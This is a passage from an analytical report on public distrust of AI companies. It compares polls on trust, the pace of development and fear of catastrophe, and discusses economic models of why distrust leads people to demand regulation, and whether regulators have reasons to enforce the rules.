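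The critics in Axios also think the companies want regulation that would favour them as the dominant firms. The same suspicion led Il Foglio to call Amodei's plan a cartel. Whether this motive explains a particular proposal depends on which companies it would burden most. Rules that applied equally to every developer would be hardest on small ones, which have less revenue to cover tests and audits. Limits on the most advanced models would mainly restrict the companies now asking for them, although they might also protect those companies from being overtaken.

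A company can be sincere while also enjoying the publicity and hoping for rules that suit it. Which of these motives people notice probably depends on how much they already trusted the company. Someone who thinks Anthropic is dishonest can dismiss its reassurances as public relations and its warnings as salesmanship, so the company can say little to change that person's mind.

### A survey before and after a talk

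Hearing the case for AI existential risk at length can change people's views, at least briefly. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views before and after the event.

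They asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people did not move at all. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. The size of the change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

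| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. The theory of informational cascades would predict this, since people with little information of their own have the most reason to rely on a speaker's. The apparent reversal among experts is based on only two people.

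The audience was not typical. People who attend a talk about AI causing human extinction are likely to be worried already, and 93 per cent of them agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers who answered a similar question about extinction gave a median estimate of 5 per cent, though their question did not assume that companies would go unimpeded. Only 89 of roughly 180 people at Harvard completed both questionnaires. Those who liked the talk may have been more willing to fill in the second one, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some respondents may have felt pressure to report a higher figure. One of the two also gave the talk whose argument they were testing.

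The study had no control group of similar people who did not hear the talk. The second questionnaire came straight after the talk, so the change in opinion may have faded within days. The researchers also did not ask about harm that AI already does, so the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from that harm remains open. They asked about the technology but not about the companies. A person who left the hall more afraid of AI might have trusted Anthropic less for building it, or more for warning of the danger.

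## What surveys show

The people who came to hear Soares at Harvard were unusually worried about AI, but national surveys find that Americans also distrust the companies building it and want development to slow down. Most say they are concerned about human survival too, though only about a quarter of voters think extinction is likely, and very few count AI among their main political issues. People can hold some of these opinions without the others. A person may think a company's managers are honest but moving too fast, or distrust them over jobs without expecting a catastrophe.

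### Trust in the companies

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll conducted within three weeks of Coxon's resignation, found that 45 per cent of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies. A Reuters/Ipsos poll a few days earlier, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, asked about the companies' efforts to prevent harm. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence in the companies. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), produced with Bentley University, covers all businesses that use AI. Anthropic (2026) commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey nearly 52,000 people.

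| Survey | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies: a lot, some, not so much or none at all | 74% not so much or none |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September 2026, 1,277 adults | Worry that AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worried |
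| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | 17–23 February 2026, 5,119 adults | Confidence in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" | 59% not too much or none |
| Gallup | 2026, US adults | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% a lot or some |
| Anthropic | 1 November–11 December 2025, 51,993 people aged 16 and over | Trust in AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15% trust them |

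The share of people with at least some trust ranges from 33 per cent in Pew's survey to 15 per cent in Anthropic's, probably because the questions were about different things. Gallup's question would cover, for example, a bank that uses a chatbot. Anthropic's question was about who should make decisions, so it comes closest to Coxon's complaint that companies have no right to decide alone. Someone could trust a developer to test its models well and still answer no to Anthropic's question.

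Results also depend on how pollsters group the answers. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 8 per cent of Americans had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the companies and 25 per cent had "some". A pollster who grouped "some" with the lower answers could report that 84 per cent lacked real confidence. Question wording can also blur the difference between trust and trustworthiness. In *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), YouGov asked Americans in November to judge the character of AI executives, whereas Quinnipiac's interviewers asked whether people trusted them.

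In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78 per cent of adults said that AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share said that they were trying to replace human workers. But 71 per cent also said that the companies were trying to bring about scientific and medical advances. At least 49 per cent must therefore have thought that the companies were seeking both power and these advances. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, these people doubt the companies' good will without thinking them wholly selfish.

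Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a survey that asked 1,566 registered voters which of eight large technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Most (59 per cent) chose none of them or were unsure, and Google came first with 10 per cent. Overall, voters had a favourable view of Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft and an unfavourable one of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, so their distrust isn't simply dislike of big technology companies. Veleonis sells business leaders advice on public opinion, so it has an interest in finding that they need such advice.

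Anthropic ranks first in the AI Safety Index, but most young Americans do not trust its chief executive, Amodei, to act responsibly on AI. In a CNBC/Generation Lab survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, 75 per cent did not trust him to do so, compared with about 70 per cent for Altman, according to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*. Voters in the Veleonis survey disliked Amodei less than Altman, but that question was about general opinion.

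Anthropic's survey is the largest by far and comes from an interested party. The company published a very poor result for its own industry, which is a reason to believe it. But it also used the publication to promote its policy proposals, and it suggested that the heaviest users, who are less worried and more trusting, may show where mainstream opinion is headed. That suggestion serves its interests as a company that sells AI, though Anthropic admits that the difference probably reflects the outlook of early adopters. The survey's margin of error of 0.6 points covers only random sampling error. A huge sample doesn't correct for any difference between people who join YouGov's online panel and people who don't.

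### The pace of development

Majorities in several polls think AI is moving too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports this result from a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports it from one by *The Economist* and YouGov. Other polls asked what should happen next, including one by CBS and YouGov in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

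| Survey | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Published October 2026, US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | February 2026, 5,119 adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
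| Economist/YouGov | Published May 2026, US adults | Pace of AI development | 71% too fast |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 2026, 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be a good or a bad thing? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026, 1,202 adults | What should US AI companies do? (four options) | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |
| CBS News | 16–18 September 2026, 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development? | Slow it down; very few would stop it completely |

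The AP-NORC and Pew figures, from polls eight months apart, are similar but not directly comparable. Pew's respondents could say they were not sure, and 16 per cent did, whereas the three answers in the AP-NORC poll add up to 99 per cent. Among people who expressed a view, 75 per cent of Pew's respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 65 per cent of AP-NORC's. This difference doesn't prove that opinion has softened, because unsure people who have to choose may mostly say "about right".

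Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a study that compared forecasts of AI's abilities by experts and by the public. Where the two differed, the public expected slower progress 71 per cent of the time. People who say AI is moving too fast may therefore be expressing doubt about how well society is coping more than a belief that superintelligence will arrive soon.

Support for a halt depends heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restrictions, found just under two-thirds of American adults in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Nearly three-quarters also favoured slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have supported both. When Quinnipiac's respondents had to pick one option, only 30 per cent chose a halt until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety. Hardly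 anyone in the CBS poll wanted a complete stop, which is much more drastic.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, more people took a side when the question included a trade-off. Asked whether slowing AI development would be good or bad, 55 per cent said good and 13 per cent said bad, while about a third were unsure or did not answer. Asked whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the world, 73 per cent chose safety and 23 per cent chose staying ahead. Among people who took a side, however, support for caution was slightly lower with the trade-off (76 per cent) than without it (81 per cent).

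Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a similar result from December 2025, when 8 in 10 voters preferred developing AI carefully over advancing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Yet most people in the CBS poll thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Many Americans evidently want both caution and a lead, and choose caution if they can have only one. None of these polls specified a downside of caution, such as a year's delay or the loss of half the American lead, and few people would oppose developing AI "safely and responsibly" when no downside is mentioned.

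### Fear of catastrophe

Nearly three in four Americans say they are concerned about AI threatening human survival, but people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll by the magazine *The Argument* in which far fewer said that extinction was likely.

| Survey | Date and sample | Question | Result |
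|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026, 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac University | Same poll | Greater concern: humans using AI to harm humanity, or autonomous AI agents doing so | 52% humans, 33% AI agents |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
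| CBS News | September 2026, 2,051 adults | Worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, or that people will use it to harm others | Most worry about AI acting alone, and more about misuse |

The finding that 73 per cent are concerned is consistent with only 27 per cent thinking extinction likely, because someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent has good reason to be concerned but would not call it likely. It is harder to explain why only 6 per cent of voters in *The Argument*'s poll listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off the list. Some may think they can do nothing about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Others may have said "likely" without giving it much thought.

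When asked to compare dangers, people put job loss and misuse ahead of AI escaping control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters lean towards economic disruption when asked whether that or loss of control worries them more. In Anthropic's survey, only three of 20 possible harms worried a majority: job loss (64 per cent), dependence on AI for thinking (56 per cent) and misinformation (52 per cent). AI "going rogue" ranked below crime, surveillance and terrorism. Every harm on the list worried at least a quarter of people, so between a quarter and a half worried about rogue AI.

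That is well below Quinnipiac's 73 per cent. Part of the gap may reflect a real change in opinion, because the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation came between the two surveys. But people who pick worries from a long list are also likely to pass over dangers that would trouble them if asked about each one directly. In the AP-NORC poll, which required no ranking, about 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

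Rogue AI is a widespread worry, though jobs and misuse are more common concerns. In Quinnipiac's poll, a third of Americans said rogue AI concerned them more than misuse. But campaigners who cite the 73 per cent as support for Coxon's argument are including people whose main fear may be criminals using chatbots.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

Respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a survey statement, and they often agree with both hopeful and fearful ones. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59.4 per cent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", and 65.9 per cent that it would "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits". At least a quarter must have agreed with both. Those answers can be consistent, because a technology could do both things,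 but quoting either figure alone could mislead readers about public opinion on AI.

Offering a middle option can change survey results substantially. In March 2026 an earlier poll in Quinnipiac University's series, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives. Fifty-five per cent said harm and 34 per cent said good. Gallup's respondents could also say that AI does equal amounts of both, and 52 per cent did, leaving 39 per cent for harm and 9 per cent for good. Gallup's question was slightly different because it asked about society, but much of the apparent optimism in the Quinnipiac poll still seems to have come from people who would have preferred a middle answer.

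Question wording seems to affect the size of majorities more than their direction. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) claims that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. The institute favours a cautious approach to AI and wrote the alternatives itself, but Reuters/Ipsos, Fox and Quinnipiac all found large majorities for caution using their own questions.

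Pollsters also reach people in different ways. Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers, whereas YouGov questions members of its online panel. Pollsters can weight an online sample to match the population by age, sex and education, but it may still contain too many people who are comfortable with technology. Even estimates of how many people use AI depend on the question. About half of adults told Pew that they use chatbots, while in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 79 per cent said they had used or interacted with AI in the past month. The second question could cover reading the AI summaries at the top of search results, which 60 per cent of Pew's respondents do.

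### Changes over time

Only identical questions can show a trend. In July 2023, 82 per cent of voters said that they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Next to Quinnipiac's 74 per cent, that might suggest that trust has grown. But the 2023 question was about executives acting as regulators, a role that people who trust them in other ways might refuse them. Several organisations have repeated a question word for word or nearly so:

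| Repeated question | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Not too much or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew) | 59% in August 2024 | 59% in February 2026 |
| Trust businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | 27% in 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
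| AI will have a negative impact on the United States over ten years (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 42% in February–March 2026 | 39% in June–July 2026 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 |

Public opinion of AI clearly worsened between 2025 and early 2026. Gallup's figures suggest that this was partly a return to the more negative views of 2023 after two better years, although trust in businesses' use of AI is still a little higher than in 2023.

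The effect of the events of summer 2026 is much harder to see in the surveys. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life hardly changed between March and September, although the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation happened in between. Reuters/Ipsos recorded a three-point rise between August and September, but its September poll alone had a three-point margin of error, so the rise could be due to chance. Both questions were about AI's effects rather than developers, and Pew last asked its question about the companies in February, so these surveys cannot show whether the summer's events reduced trust in developers.

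Pew's total did not change, but Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions. In 2024, 60 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of Democrats lacked confidence in the companies. By 2026 the share had fallen to 53 per cent among Republicans and risen to 65 per cent among Democrats. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI also rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats, so people may partly be judging the industry by who is in the White House.

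### Age, party and use

Opinion of AI has worsened most among young adults. In Gallup's surveys, the share of people aged 18 to 29 with at least some trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30 to 20 per cent in a year, while the share with none at all rose from 29 to 41 per cent. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47 per cent of this age group expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30 per cent of people aged 65 and over.

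Jobs and the environment seem to matter more than existential risk in young people's views of AI. Annenberg found that 69 per cent of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on employment, compared with 50 per cent of the oldest group. For the environment, 67 per cent of people under 30 expected a negative effect, compared with 35 per cent of the oldest group. General concern about AI, however, hardly varies with age. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 35 per cent of the youngest generation and 39 per cent of baby boomers were very concerned.

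Democrats and Republicans differ most over the speed of AI development and over the companies. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The parties nearly agree on job losses, which worried 67 per cent of Democrats and 62 per cent of Republicans in Anthropic's survey. According to Gallup, Republicans still trust businesses' use of AI more than other groups do, but their trust fell six points in a year, to 35 per cent.

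Heavy users of AI are less hostile to it than other people, but the public as a whole has become more negative as use has grown. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29 per cent of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54 per cent of people who had not used it in the past month. Anthropic found that its heaviest users were more trusting of every institution it asked about, including AI companies. Between April 2025 and March 2026, however, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that they used AI for research rose from 37 to 51 per cent, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent.

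Public opinion of AI got worse as its use spread. If a tenth of the population went from non-use to heavy use and adopted the opinions of Annenberg's heavy users, the national share of pessimists would fall by 2.5 points. The decline in opinion suggests either that something else outweighed this effect or that using AI doesn't change many minds.

People may use AI because they already like it, and stop if they come to dislike it. British figures fit this explanation. In a YouGov survey reported in TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, 55 per cent of people who used AI less than weekly had an unfavourable view of AI companies, compared with 69 per cent of those who had given it up. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people twice. Between its two surveys, the share of non-users rose from 16 to 21 per cent and non-users became more negative,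 while heavy users became less negative and the national average barely moved. These changes would be expected if disappointed users stopped using AI, but the groups contain only a few hundred people each, so chance may account for some of the change.

Many people also use AI without trusting it, because it is useful or their work requires it. In March, only 21 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, less than half the share who used it for research. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she regularly uses AI to create assignments, and complained that the government lets AI companies "do whatever they want".

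Knowing more about AI doesn't reliably reassure people. In the March Quinnipiac poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. Those who said they knew a great deal were also more likely to be very excited about it (12 per cent, compared with 3 per cent).

### Other countries

Britons dislike AI companies about as much as the American surveys would suggest. In the YouGov survey, 59 per cent had an unfavourable opinion of them, compared with 54 per cent for energy utilities, 52 per cent for arms manufacturers and 50 per cent for big technology companies in general. Social media companies were more unpopular, at 64 per cent, and YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* describes tobacco and gambling firms as far more unpopular. The nine-point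 gap between AI companies and big technology companies suggests that the result reflects more than a general dislike of big business. Supporters of different parties hardly disagree, unlike in the United States. Daily users of AI are the only group in which more people like the companies than dislike them.

Multi-country surveys are mostly about AI products, so they measure opinions of developers only indirectly. In spring 2025 Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Stanford HAI reports that 59 per cent thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55 per cent a year earlier, and 52 per cent said these products made them nervous. North Americans and Europeans tended to be less excited and more nervous than people elsewhere.

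Opinion of AI improved in parts of the European Union between 2022 and 2025. The share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France, though both countries remained less optimistic than parts of Asia and Latin America. Gallup found that American opinion also improved until 2025 but has since worsened, so European opinion may have worsened too.

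In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80 per cent of people expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and more were excited than nervous. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia. But in India, nervousness rose by 14 points in a year, the largest increase in any country, while excitement rose by only two.

Expectations about jobs differ just as much and may explain part of the gap. In another survey that Stanford HAI cites, 67 per cent of Americans and 68 per cent of Canadians expected AI to eliminate jobs and disrupt industries. In Japan, South Korea and India, more than 60 per cent expected it to create more jobs than it eliminated. Employees' trust in AI at work follows a similar pattern. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries and found that 53 per cent of employees trusted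 it overall, compared with 40 to 48 per cent in most North American and European countries.

Online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are younger, more urban and better educated than the general population. In Nigeria, for instance, the Melbourne survey had too many educated city dwellers. Its researchers report that the differences between countries remain after they control for age and education, but those controls cannot correct for the absence of people who are not online.

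## How distrust becomes support for regulation

Distrust of AI companies would naturally lead people to want regulation if they thought the government could do better, but most Americans doubt that it will. In the May CBS News poll that asked about companies' motives, two-thirds said government policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure appropriate use of AI. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), Pew's February survey found that 67 per cent of Americans distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 per cent distrusted the companies, so at least a quarter must have distrusted both.

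Large majorities of Americans want AI to be regulated. In polling by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65 per cent of Americans, and 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The survey company Verasight found that 57 per cent of US voters wanted the government to regulate AI significantly, and another 34 per cent wanted some regulation.

### Doubts about government

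Americans are unusually sceptical of their government as a regulator of AI. Stanford HAI reports that in a 30-country Ipsos survey in spring 2025, 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country. The average was 54 per cent, and the highest was 81 per cent, in Singapore. A Pew survey the same spring found more trust. In that survey, 47 per cent of Americans did not trust their government to regulate AI "effectively", and 44 per cent did. Almost as many (43 per cent) trusted the European Union to do so.

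Some people distrust government because they fear it will regulate AI badly, and others because they fear it will not regulate AI at all. Both groups would give the same answer to the CBS question, but the second has no reason to oppose a law. In a 2025 survey covering all 50 states, cited by Stanford HAI, 41 per cent of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27 per cent thought it would go too far. More than a third were unsure.

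People can also distrust the government and still prefer it to a company. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults in June 2026. When asked to pick whom they would trust more to judge whether a model was safe, people favoured the government over Anthropic by two to one. Verasight also reports that only 9 per cent thought AI companies' own proposals for regulation were genuine. Pew's respondents, who judged the government and the companies separately, were slightly harsher on the government. The two surveys are compatible, because a company that judges its own model has an obvious interest in passing it.

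### Why people want rules from officials they distrust

Economists noticed the same pattern long before chatbots were widely used. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) presents a model to explain why people in countries with bad governments want more government intervention.

Everyone in the model grows up either "civic" or "uncivic". A person can do routine work, which adds nothing and harms nobody, or start a business, whose output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An uncivic person's business also does damage e to society, for example through pollution or dangerous goods. Since e is greater than 1, the damage always exceeds the business's output.

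Voters then decide whether people need official permission to start a business. Officials come from the same population as everyone else and cannot tell which applicants are civic, so a civic official refuses them all to be safe. An uncivic official sells permission for a bribe, which civic applicants refuse to pay. The official earns most by charging 1/2, because a higher bribe would drive away too many of the other applicants.

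Let u be the uncivic share of the population. Apart from a tiny bonus for civic businesses, society's net output per person is

- without regulation: 1/2 − u × e
- with regulation: (u²/2) × (3/4 − e)

The first formula takes the average output of a business, 1/2, and subtracts the damage. The second is smaller in size because a business opens only when an uncivic applicant meets an uncivic official, which happens with probability u², and can afford the bribe, which half of applicants can. Those that open produce 3/4 on average. If e is 2, the results are:

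| Uncivic share of the population | Net output without regulation | Net output with regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| 27.3% | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.16 |
| 100% | −1.50 | −0.63 |

Voters are therefore better off with regulation once more than about 27 per cent of people are uncivic. As Aghion and colleagues put it, "Government is bad, but business is worse." In the last row of the table, every official takes bribes, but regulation still cuts society's loss by more than half because the bribe keeps half of the harmful businesses from opening.

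Regulation also affects how people choose to behave. When businesses need permission, uncivic people can profit by paying and collecting bribes. The next generation is then less civic, which gives voters more reason to keep the rules. Without regulation, nobody can collect bribes, and the small bonus for civic businesses is enough to make people civic. A society therefore settles into either high trust and light regulation or low trust and heavy regulation.

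### Evidence for the model

Aghion and colleagues compared up to 57 countries and found that entrepreneurs had to complete more steps to open a business legally where more people said that one "can't be too careful" in dealing with others. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps between countries. The correlation disappeared among poor countries, partly because several former communist countries had high distrust but light regulation. In their model, these countries are still moving from one state to the other.

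Surveys of individuals are more relevant to the puzzle about AI. People with no confidence in major companies were more likely than others to want the government to take more responsibility for providing for people, but the effect was small, at 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Distrust of civil servants made no clear difference, as the model would predict if people compare officials with something worse. In former communist countries, people who distrusted foreign companies were 8 percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy might be preferable to a market one. Even people who distrusted the government were 3 percentage points more likely to say so.

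The researchers used the fall of communism to test whether regulation also affects trust. Between about 1990 and 2000, acceptance of bribery rose 8 points more in the former communist countries than in the rich democracies, and distrust of civil servants rose about 12 points more. Distrust of companies and of other people also rose, but by amounts that could be due to chance. Deregulation may not have been the cause, because these countries went through so much other upheaval at the same time. Aghion and colleagues say their evidence is consistent with the model but does not prove it.

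### How far the model applies to AI

The model's main idea applies well to AI because the damage falls on people who have no dealings with the business. The greater the damage, the fewer harmful businesses voters should tolerate. If the damage e is 10 instead of 2, they should support regulation when as few as about 5 per cent of people are uncivic. Someone who thinks a single careless developer could kill everyone has reason to want rules even from a clumsy government.

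The comparison fails in another respect. In the model, corrupt officials do some good because bribes keep out the least productive businesses, which do as much damage as the others. In AI, the most capable developers are probably the most dangerous, and they can also best afford lobbyists and lawyers. Corrupt officials would stop the small developers and let through the ones people fear most. Poor regulation may still be better than none if the agency is merely slow or heavy-handed, but the case for it is much weaker if the largest developers control the agency.

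The cross-country data also measure burdens such as extra paperwork for opening a shop, which are weak evidence of whether people want a government to test the AI models of a few very large companies.

### What kind of regulation people want

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults online in seven countries in December 2025, asking about AI directly. Average agreement with the statement that AI requires regulation was 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person then saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals, three pairs each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one proposal from each pair.

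The researchers randomly varied each proposal's aim, who would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. This let them work out how much each feature affected people's choices.

| Feature | Overall preference | Size of the gap | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | People's safety over technological innovation | 12 points | Strongest in the UK, Germany and the US; weakest in China and India |
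| Who writes the rules | Governments over technology firms | About 3 points | Slight preference for firms in Brazil; no clear preference in India or South Africa |
| Level | International over national | About 3 points | National preferred in China; no clear preference in the US |

The preference for safety is the most reliable result, since it held in all three areas and hardly depended on the order of the questions. The preference for governments over firms was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third blocks than in the first. As the average gap is only about 3 points, people may have had almost no preference in the first block. In the workplace area, they showed no clear preference between governments and firms.

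Even the preference for safety depends on what people are asked to weigh it against. In a survey by Ipsos and Google, cited by Stanford HAI, 58 per cent of people worldwide thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI, and 41 per cent thought it more important to protect affected industries through regulation. India leaned towards regulation in that survey but had one of the weakest preferences for safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's. Protecting an industry from competition and protecting people from harm are different aims, and a person may want one without the other.

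People with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety than people with none of these, and more about having governments write the rules. Both differences were about 9 percentage points. Since most officials and company executives belong to the first group, they may underestimate how much caution other people want.

Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about superintelligence or extinction. Their results show that people want AI regulation to put safety first, but not which restrictions on frontier developers people would accept.

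### Whether distrust causes the demand

Six countries appear in both Lundgren and Tallberg's study and the Ipsos survey of trust in government. Together the two surveys suggest that support for regulation is highest where people trust their government least to regulate AI:

| Country | Trust their government to regulate AI (Ipsos, spring 2025) | Average support for AI regulation, 1 to 7 (Lundgren and Tallberg, December 2025) |
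|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 5.40 |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 5.54 |
| Brazil | 48% | 5.28 |
| Germany | 49% | 5.30 |
| South Africa | 55% | 5.07 |
| India | 65% | 4.77 |

The correlation is very strong (about −0.9), but six countries are too few to prove much. China, which is missing from the Ipsos chart, had the highest support for regulation, at 5.59. Fear may explain the pattern better than distrust does, since people in North America and Europe tend to be more nervous about AI.

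Lundgren and Tallberg's results for individuals support that explanation. People who saw AI as a risk were more likely to want regulation, while neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government made a significant difference. Taken at face value, this contradicts the idea that distrust of companies creates demand for regulation.

However, their analysis may hide part of the effect because it compares people who see AI as equally risky. If someone distrusts OpenAI, concludes that AI developed by such companies is dangerous, and therefore wants rules, the analysis would attribute that view entirely to the perceived danger, even though distrust came first. Lundgren and Tallberg also describe the analysis as exploratory, because they did not plan it before they collected the data.

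Trust seems to affect who people want to regulate AI. People with more confidence in their government had a stronger preference for government rules, while those with more confidence in technology companies still leaned towards such rules, but only slightly. A scandal at an AI company might therefore discredit self-regulation more than it increases demand for regulation, which is already high, unless it also makes the technology look more dangerous.

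### Rules that require less trust

Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents had to choose between governments and technology firms, but many people trust neither. Liability law, independent standards and expert agencies reduce how much the public has to rely on governments or firms.

Under liability law, a developer pays for the harm its product causes. Victims do not have to believe the company's assurances, and they can sue without waiting for officials to act. Courts also see evidence that the public does not. But victims have to prove what caused their losses, and no company can pay more than it owns. Liability therefore gives a developer a reason to prevent ordinary accidents but too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, which might destroy the company and kill everyone who could sue it.

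Independent standards set out in advance which tests a model must pass, so people do not have to accept a developer's own definition of safe. Someone still has to check the results, and an auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

An expert agency can examine a model before release and require changes, as aviation regulators do with aircraft. This appeals to people who distrust politicians more than they distrust specialists. In the 2023 poll in which most voters rejected regulation by technology executives, 56 per cent supported a federal agency for AI and 14 per cent opposed one, according to Axios. But an agency still needs politicians to fund it and appoint its leaders, and it must compete with developers for staff who understand the models.

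Safety rules would meet only some of the demand for government action. Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for regulation, cites a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which almost 75 per cent of Americans wanted the government to prevent job losses from AI. Safety tests and liability laws would not prevent those losses.

### Telling good regulators from bad

Auditors and agencies improve safety only if they have a reason to do their job. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem by modeling users, developers and regulators. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers whether to pay for safety, and regulators whether to pay for enforcement. People tend to copy others in their group who are doing better.

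A regulator receives funding b when users adopt AI, and enforcing the rules costs it c. If users cannot tell which regulators enforce the rules, a regulator receives b whether or not it enforces them, but loses c if it does. Regulators therefore stop enforcing the rules, and developers stop paying for safety because nobody will punish them. Heavier penalties make no difference, since nobody imposes them. Users still adopt the unsafe system if it does them more good than harm, and otherwise avoid it.

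Governments could reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, but this can produce a cycle. When regulators enforce the rules, developers act safely. Regulators then have nobody left to catch, so they stop enforcing the rules and unsafe development returns.

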